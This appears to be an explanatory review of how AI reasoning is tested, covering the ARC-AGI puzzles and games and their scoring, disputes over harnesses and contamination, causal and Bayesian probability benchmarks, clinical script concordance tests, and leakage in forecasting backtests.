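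Zhao and colleagues' small models had to extend a pattern with no explanation, while Qwen could read a description of the new rules. This difference may explain why the two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions. Both results are consistent with models being able to apply an unfamiliar rule when someone explains it, but less reliably as the required output looks less like anything in their training data. The sharp drop between the two translation tasks also supports this, although the second task had more rules as well.

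### What control costs

With adjustable puzzles, testers can generate as many new questions as they need and check every step exactly. The size of a puzzle sets the length of its solution but doesn't measure how unfamiliar the puzzle is. Testers can measure unfamiliarity by training a model from scratch, but such a model has almost no knowledge and can't make use of an explanation.

These tasks also differ from ordinary work. A programmer can run the code, notice an error and fix it, whereas one bad move ends a puzzle attempt. As Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge, few real problems allow a program to check every step. The puzzles supply all the information needed for a definite answer, so they reveal little about reasoning under uncertainty. The model also receives the rules in advance, whereas a player of the games in the ARC-AGI tests has to discover them.

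OLMo offers a partial compromise, because it is a general language model with public training data. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight public collections, including OLMo's, for 19 pieces of text from their tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But OLMo scored zero on the hardest translation task. Qwen did best on that task, and the search is only indirect evidence for Qwen and GPT-4o, because their training data aren't public.

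## The ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar tasks

In the ARC-AGI tests, a model has to work out the rules either from a few worked examples or by trial and error.

The idea behind the tests comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or extensive practice. A program that has played millions of games of Go may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, as explained in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded and which runs the tests. If two people become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten rounds and the other after a thousand, a test of skill would rate them the same, but Chollet's definition favours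 the quick learner, provided that neither had played anything similar before.

A test based on this definition has to control for prior knowledge and practice. The ARC-AGI tasks use no words or facts about the world. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple counting, and the difference between inside and outside. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), children typically acquire this knowledge before age four. To limit the value of practice, each task has its own rule, and official scores come from hidden tasks.

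### The grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Here is a very small one, with digits for colours, 0 for a blank cell and slashes between rows:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | 020 / 000 / 000 | 020 / 020 / 020 |
| Example B | 000 / 500 / 000 | 000 / 500 / 500 |
| Test | 0030 / 7000 / 0000 | ? |

Example A fits at least two rules. The marked cell's colour could fill the whole column, or it could run down from that cell to the bottom edge. Example B rules out the first, because the cell above the 5 stays blank. The solver then has to apply the second rule to a wider grid with two marked cells, which gives 0030 / 7030 / 7030.

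Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and usually about three examples. The solver has two attempts to produce the output grid. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, often combine several rules. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize sends the semi-private set to commercial models on companies' servers, so those puzzles could leak. It keeps the private set for a competition in which entries run without internet access. Between two and ten untrained people tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that some people can solve each puzzle, but not that a typical person would.

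Models that answered without written reasoning made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Specialised systems did better. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. A 2024 entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which trains a model further on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

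In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model failed some puzzles that people find easy.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The winner of the 2025 competition got 24% on the private set. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% (also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). On 120 puzzles, that score has a margin of error of about five points.

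### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned from earlier ones.

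Models are told only that they are playing a game, that they should win, and which actions are available. They have to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that human testers received the same information. However, people saw a picture, while models received the grid as text.

The games involve no chance, so all of the player's uncertainty comes from ignorance, which exploration can remove. Except on the easy opening levels, the designers allowed random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked whether a single program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

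The public can play 25 of the games. The rest are hidden, with 55 in the semi-private set and 55 in the private set. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score depends on whether a player wins and how many actions the player needs. An action is a move in the game, so thinking, writing notes and running code don't count. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needed, but not how much computation.

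ARC Prize tested ten people on each game. For each level, it ranked those who finished by their number of actions and took the middle one as the human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)².

Later levels have more weight. Here is an example with three levels, although the real games have at least six:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
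|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | did not finish | 0 | 3 |

The game score is the weighted average,

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.25,

or 25%. The average over all games is the Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, when finishing would earn at most 4%.

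A model that needs fewer actions than the baseline earns a bonus, which can make up for a slow level in the same game. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level score can reach 1.32. The paper's text, however, gives the maximum as 115%. In either case, the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 3/6, or 50%, in the example.

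A model can win every game and still have a low RHAE. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on every level, it scores 25%. The average person also scores below 100%, because the baseline for a level excludes everyone who failed to finish it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

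### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The best model scored 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the best verified score was still only 1.5% by 30 June. That score rose to 7.8% in July, and in September ARC Prize published two very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The December scores come from Faisal's report.

| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Provider's harness |
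|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the model's actions with those of people. In a run with the provider's harness at the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is a median, so about half of the people who finish a level do at least as well as the baseline. ARC Prize found that the best models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. It had expected models to go on needing many more actions than people even once they could win.

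Astra cost much more per game than human testers did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

The competition has an ARC-AGI-3 track, and entries must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This entry uses an open-weight Qwen model that tries short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files for later use.

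### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's two scores differ because of what the software around the model retains between actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple: it discards the model's private reasoning after every action but keeps a record of the moves and the short notes in the model's replies. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. One view of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record holds at most about 42 views. People need about 50 actions to complete one level of the game vc33, so the record of a model's first moves could be dropped before it finishes that level.

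OpenAI tried two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much. The model itself was unchanged, so its lower score was partly due to forgetting rather than an inability to learn.

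The 38.3% isn't comparable with Sol's official 7.8%, which comes from the harder semi-private games. The Decoder, a technology site, reported that OpenAI's result beat the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but that score appears to be official, which would mean the two results come from different games. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score. Even so, ARC Prize's tests of Astra on the semi-private games confirm that these settings can make a large difference.

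Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are acceptable if their makers didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He conceded that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this was tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness built for the games. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, correct it, and use it to plan. It scored 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

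Those scores come from the public games, which anyone designing a harness can study. ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80%, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the higher score, which can only raise the average. Schema shows that models can play these games very well with the right procedure, but it doesn't show how much of that procedure they would have found without help.

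ARC Prize has its own evidence that custom harnesses don't work on every game. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. That is too strong, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games, and the harness worked on TR87.

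ARC Prize now publishes both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness tests all models under the same conditions, and each model must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, should succeed under these conditions. The provider's harness shows how well a model does with the memory its makers designed for it.

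The provider's figure seems more relevant to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because human testers had no notepad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard figure is better for comparing companies, though it partly measures note-taking. Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, while its score with the provider's harness never fell below 96.7%, even at the no-reasoning setting.

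### Errors in the May replays

Before the scores rose, ARC Prize studied how models were failing. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game. They had AI coding agents compare these strategies with the written reasoning in 160 replays from May, then checked the findings by hand. They found three common errors.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had seen both the turning and the pouring by its sixth move, but it never connected the two and scored zero.

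Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

The remaining error was winning a level for the wrong reason. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

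Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In one game, GPT-5.5 recognised that the pieces moved as mirror images, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize didn't publish rates for these errors. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode that prompted it to explain itself, not from its scored runs.

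OpenAI's later finding suggests another explanation for some of this. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to interpret the game again each time, which could make it drift from one theory to another. This explains Opus's errors less well, because Opus held on to its wrong theories.

Newer models can't be making these mistakes often when they use the provider's harness. Astra finished almost every level there in fewer actions than most successful players, which it could hardly have done if it regularly misunderstood the rules. In the standard harness, it kept compact notes on positions, rules and plans, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but still lost more than a third of the available score. It might still have made some of the May errors in those runs, but ARC Prize's report on Astra describes its successes rather than its failures.

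### Better generalisation or a familiar format

These results may mean that models have become much better at handling unfamiliar tasks, or that this kind of task has become familiar to them.

Chollet and colleagues argued for the second reading in their report on the 2025 competition. While solving a grid puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

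Hidden puzzles can't prevent this if they closely resemble the public ones. A company could have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After enough rounds, few hidden puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they can't tell whether companies did it on purpose or how much it raised the scores. The colours prove that the model was exposed to ARC data, but knowing that 3 is green doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

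Small specialised models partly support this reading. One with 7 million parameters reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and in 2026 one with 76 million, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Models this small have little general knowledge, so a fair score on the puzzles doesn't require broad ability. Similarly, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with GPT-5.2 after adjusting the prompt and the code around the model.

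The case for real generalisation is stronger on ARC-AGI-3, because its hidden games differ more from the public ones. OpenAI's two settings also tripled Sol's score without further training, so that gain can't have come from extra practice. But the settings don't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, since both scores come from the standard harness. The models themselves had improved, perhaps through better general reasoning, better note-taking, or practice on games built to resemble ARC-AGI-3.

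Outsiders can't tell these apart without knowing the training data. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but detecting thousands of practice games in a model's training is much harder than refusing a custom harness. By Chollet's own definition, the test is incomplete, because it measures how many actions a model needs within a game but not how much similar practice it had beforehand.

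The two readings are also compatible. A person who has played hundreds of video games learns the next one faster, and that ability is useful even though it depends on experience. It is still uncertain how far the skill extends beyond small games on a grid. The first scores on a new format would be better evidence, because companies would have had no time to prepare. On ARC-AGI-3, the first scores were below 1%, even though models were already doing well on ARC-AGI-2. That looks like a failure to generalise, although the standard harness probably lowered the scores.

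ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Its position in April was less generous, when the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described language models as still bound to task-specific training. ARC Prize doesn't say that Astra is an AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas rather than apply known ones.

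## Problems with a calculable probability

Exploration can remove all uncertainty from the ARC-AGI games. In other problems some uncertainty has to remain, but the tester can calculate exactly how much.

The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose a medical test comes back positive for 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and for 9% of people who don't. If 1% of people have the disease, then 10 people in 1,000 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people test positive too. Only 9 of the 98 people with a positive result are therefore ill, or about 9%. As a formula,

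P(ill | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09.

If 20% of people have the disease, the same calculation gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.072), or about 71%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, because a positive result is ten times as likely from an ill person as from a healthy one. It therefore multiplies the odds of illness by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99 in the first case and from 1:4 to 10:4 in the second.

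Versions of the 1% problem appear in many textbooks, usually with a warning that the answer is surprisingly low. A model that has memorised the textbook answer may give "about 9%" whatever the base rate (the share of people who have the disease), and one that ignores the base rate may give 90% both times. Only a model that does the calculation gets both versions right. However, the question supplies every number and makes the formula fairly obvious.

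### Causal questions from a generator

In CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, choosing the method is part of the task. A program picks a diagram of causes and effects, assigns probabilities, turns them into a short story with a yes/no question, and computes the answer. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes more than 10,000 such questions, which cover association (do people who take the drug recover more often?), intervention (would giving people the drug help?) and counterfactuals (would this patient have recovered without it?).

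An example from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, shows how association and intervention differ. Technicians charged 500 batteries either slowly or fast, and the records show how many kept more than 80% of their capacity:

| | Slow charging | Fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older production line | 22 of 108 | 20 of 113 |
| Newer production line | 182 of 233 | 31 of 46 |
| Both lines | 204 of 341 (60%) | 51 of 159 (32%) |

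Slow charging looks 28 points better, but technicians used it mostly on batteries from the newer line, which lasted longer anyway. To find out what would happen if every battery were on the slow setting, we take the success rate for each line and weight it by that line's share of all 500 batteries:

0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 ≈ 0.526.

This is called the back-door adjustment. It gives about 45% for fast charging, so the real benefit of slow charging is only about seven points.

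If the question were simply "Does slow charging help?", a model could compare 60% with 32%, skip the adjustment and still be right. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that many CLadder questions allow this kind of shortcut. When a question asks about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the right answer, even if the text contains seven. A random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees, scored 87% on CLadder after training on surface features of the questions, while current reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

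Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a correct solution needs. Without the causal diagram and background conditions, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A model that reasoned properly should drop to 50% without the numbers, so the researchers think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data.

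That last step is too strict. Suppose a question gives a 90% recovery rate with a drug and omits the rate without it. The missing rate is probably lower, so "yes, the drug helps" is a sensible guess. If both rates were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, this kind of guess would be right 75% of the time. The small effect of removing the diagram is better evidence of a shortcut, though it may also mean that the diagram rarely changes the answer.

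On CounterBench, a similar benchmark with abstract variable names, the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that if the models had relied on the same surface patterns as the random forest, they should have done well there too. Scores so close to chance could also come from a fault in the questions or the prompts.

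Asking for a number makes it much harder to be right by luck. Potash gave five problems like the battery example to seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and all but two answers matched the adjusted rate. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave the unadjusted rate once (67.35% instead of 60.5%, and 37.5% instead of 27.5%). So current models can do this calculation, but the test had only five problems, and each one stated that the production line was the only factor to adjust for.

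### Updating over several rounds

Evidence often arrives a little at a time. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three new flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, but never states them.

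Suppose the user picks a nonstop flight of four and a half hours for $750 over a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100. The user may like short flights or direct ones, or may even prefer high prices, which the task allows. A good assistant keeps all these possibilities open until later choices distinguish between them. The researchers' program, the Bayesian Assistant, does this exactly by starting with 624 equally likely sets of preferences and applying Bayes' rule after each choice.

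After each round, the researchers measured accuracy on 100 new sets of flights. Random guessing would get 33%.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
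| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first round, and giving them 30 rounds didn't help much. Training Gemma to copy the Bayesian Assistant worked better than training it on the right answers, even though the Assistant's early guesses were often wrong. A likely reason is that nobody could work out the right answer from one round of evidence, whereas the Assistant's guess always follows from what the user has done so far. The benefit carried over to hotel recommendations and shopping for real products.

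The untrained models are all long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The test also measures only which flight a model picks. A model that gives the best flight a probability of 40% and one that gives it 95% make the same recommendation, though at most one of them has updated correctly.

*BayesBench* (2026) tests models' probabilities directly. A model sees 50 film ratings from one user in sequence, with neutral labels in place of the film titles, and the testers compare its probability for each type of user with the probability given by Bayes' rule. Models could infer the user's type from the ratings alone. Some also predicted the user's other ratings better when the question named the type to which they had given the highest probability.

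### Judgements that have to fit together

Even when nobody knows the right probability, related probabilities have to be consistent. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. The chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain should equal the chance of rain or cold. The models' answers systematically broke rules like this one, in much the same pattern as people's answers do.

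One explanation is that each judgement shifts towards 50%. Suppose a model's underlying estimates are 30% for rain, 40% for cold without rain and 70% for rain or cold, which are consistent. If it moves each one a fifth of the way to 50%, it reports 34%, 42% and 66%. The first two now add up to 76%, ten percentage points more than the third.

Checking the simplest rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1, would not reveal this error, because the model would give 34% for rain and 66% for no rain, which add up to 100%. A model can therefore pass this test perfectly and still fail others.

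The four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2) are now outdated, but GPT-5 shows a similar split. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) asked the model 78 questions about which candidate would win certain states in the 2020 US election, and repeated this 553 times to match the number of people in an earlier study. GPT-5's probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by 25 points on average. Yet in 18.8% of its answers about two events both happening, GPT-5 rated the combination as more likely than one of the events alone, which is impossible. People made this error in 58.5% of their answers.

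The first rule was easier for GPT-5 to follow because its context included its last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it gave Trump's chance in Ohio after Biden's, it could subtract Biden's from 100.

Potash avoided this by asking each question in a separate conversation. In one problem, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their past reports whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 25.8% that the newspaper is careful, 11.4% that the plant will close if it is, and 37.4% if it isn't. The overall chance of closure must then be

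0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

The model gives each of these probabilities separately, and the test compares its direct answer for closure with the one its other answers imply. The two differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by more for the other five models. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent.

All seven models were almost perfectly consistent when a problem stated every number and had one simple unknown. They were less consistent when a claim depended on several linked facts and the evidence came in phrases such as "almost always correct". On those problems, Haiku's average gap was as large as the difference between 50% and 69%.

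Some of the inconsistency came from wording. Potash asked some questions in three ways and found that GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would help. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but more of it persisted across the three wordings. Longer reasoning made no clear difference. The two most consistent models wrote the least, about 400 to 500 tokens per answer, compared with 16,900 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

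A large gap between the direct and implied answers is also a useful warning of error when the right answer is unknown. In every model, the direct answers with the largest gaps were at least twice as far from the truth as the consistent ones. Some link is inevitable, because two answers that disagree can't both be right. The gap doesn't show which answer to trust, and replacing the direct answer with the implied one would have increased the error more often than reduced it.

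### Two debaters who both expect to win

In a debate, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so their estimates can be checked for consistency without an answer key. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models. Each debate had three rounds of speeches, and each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its speeches.

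The debaters' average confidence that they would win should have been 50%, but it was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end, by which time both sides had read most of each other's arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher.

Sensible debaters would average 50% confidence across many debates. Two of them might occasionally both be optimistic, because each sees its own latest speech before its opponent's reply, but they would both be pessimistic in other debates. A difference in skill can't explain the result either, because confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when models debated copies of themselves. When the instructions said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models' average confidence started at 50% and still rose to 57.1%.

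The instructions asked models to think of their confidence as a bet in dollars, and some may have treated the bet as a show of commitment rather than a probability. People have the same problem. Prasad and Nguyen cite an average confidence of 65% among college debaters. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, have long since been replaced, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than for how current models behave.

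### Estimates of unknown quantities

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) contains 178 questions built by combining conditions at random in data on health, salaries and company finance. For example, a model might have to estimate the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. The answer can be calculated from a health survey, but probably nobody has published it. The model has to answer with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve centred on 95 kg with most of its probability between 88 and 102 kg.

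Each question has a true value but no single correct distribution, because a sensible range depends on the information the model has. The researchers therefore compared each of the model's estimates with one based on five random records from the same group. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the true value than the five-record estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the company questions and 37% of the salary questions. Against estimates based on 30 records, the figures were 38%, 51% and 9%.

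An estimate no more informative than a handful of records can still be useful. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five records beat using the records alone about 70% of the time in each of the three fields.

The widths of the ranges were less reliable. Models' ranges tended to be too narrow for health and company finance and too wide for salaries, and their centres were too high more often than they should have been. Narrower ranges went with smaller errors on the health questions, but not consistently on the others. Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made little difference. These models are out of date, so the test needs repeating on newer ones.

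### Clinical judgement

Medicine combines all these difficulties, and often nobody can calculate the right probability. Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess this sort of judgement. Suppose a patient has a fever, a headache and a slightly stiff neck, and the doctor suspects meningitis. The candidate then learns that two people in the same house have flu, and rates how this affects the likelihood of meningitis on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely", with no change in the middle.

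The answer key comes from a panel of experts. Usually, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit, and each other answer earns credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose it. If six of ten experts choose "less likely", three choose "no more or less likely" and one chooses "much less likely", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a benchmark of 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), the reasoning model o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior residents and fully qualified doctors. According to AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, the researchers blamed overconfidence. All four models are from 2024, so these scores are also out of date.

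A 2026 study of 21 models found a related weakness. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models usually named the right disease once they had all the information, but did much worse at listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* adds that they did poorly on the list when information was lacking, which is when a doctor needs it. Part of the difference may come from the marking, since a complete list is harder to get right than a single name.

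In August 2026, researchers made 500 multiple-choice medical questions less certain by adding phrases that cast doubt on the information or by deleting the correct option, in which case the model should decline to choose. Accuracy fell as the uncertainty grew, but the models' confidence didn't fall to match, and some models kept choosing a wrong option with high confidence. Deleting the correct option is the clearer test because every remaining choice is wrong, although anyone used to exams tends to assume that one option must be right. Adding doubtful phrases should probably lower confidence, but nobody can say by how much.

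### When the experts disagree

A score of 63.6% on a script concordance test doesn't mean that a model got 63.6% of the questions right. In the meningitis example, a typical member of the panel would earn

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77,

or 77%. The only way to get 100% is to choose the most popular answer every time, which rewards predicting the panel. The scores of doctors who took the same test are therefore a better yardstick than 100%.

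Whether partial credit makes sense also depends on why the experts disagree. One may work in a hospital that sees more meningitis and so start from a higher base rate. Two others may agree on how far the probability should move but differ on whether to call that "less likely" or "much less likely". Partial credit makes sense in both cases, but not if an expert misread the question. Asking the experts for percentages before and after the new information would help to separate these cases.

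A unanimous panel can be wrong too, for example if all its members neglect the base rate. One patient's outcome can't show whether the panel is right, but records from enough similar patients could. Researchers could count how often people with and without meningitis had flu in the house, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the probability should move. Such records are too few for most combinations of symptoms, so the panel is often the best answer key available.

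## Forecasts of real events

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, whereas testers may never learn who was right when a panel of doctors disagrees about a patient. In one 2026 tournament, forecasters had to say how likely OpenAI was to file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Nobody knew the answer in January, so no model could have memorised it, and forecasters had to weigh incomplete evidence about an event with no exact precedent. Other questions are less novel. For example, next week's temperature at a French weather station is uncertain, but there are long records of similar weeks.

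A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and that AI solved one within months. Alexander's stronger evidence is that forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year.

In live forecasting, the model answers before the event and the tester waits for the outcome, sometimes for years. In a backtest, the event has already happened, but after the model's training data ends, and the model has to forecast as if from an earlier date. Backtests give results immediately, but it is hard to keep later information out of them.

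### How backtests leak answers

Including a question in a backtest can give away its answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller couldn't confirm a "no" until 2040. Similarly, a forecaster in 2021 might have wondered whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The researchers found such giveaways in at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid them by using only questions for which they could already confirm every possible answer.

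Questions written from news reports have a related fault. One benchmark asked whether someone would find a body in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this benchmark, without giving it any news. It picked the right option out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

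Many forecasting systems also search the web, so a backtest has to hide pages written after the simulated forecast date. Search engines do this badly. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize it won that October. The ranking of old pages can leak information too. A search for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, probably because the pandemic later made it famous.

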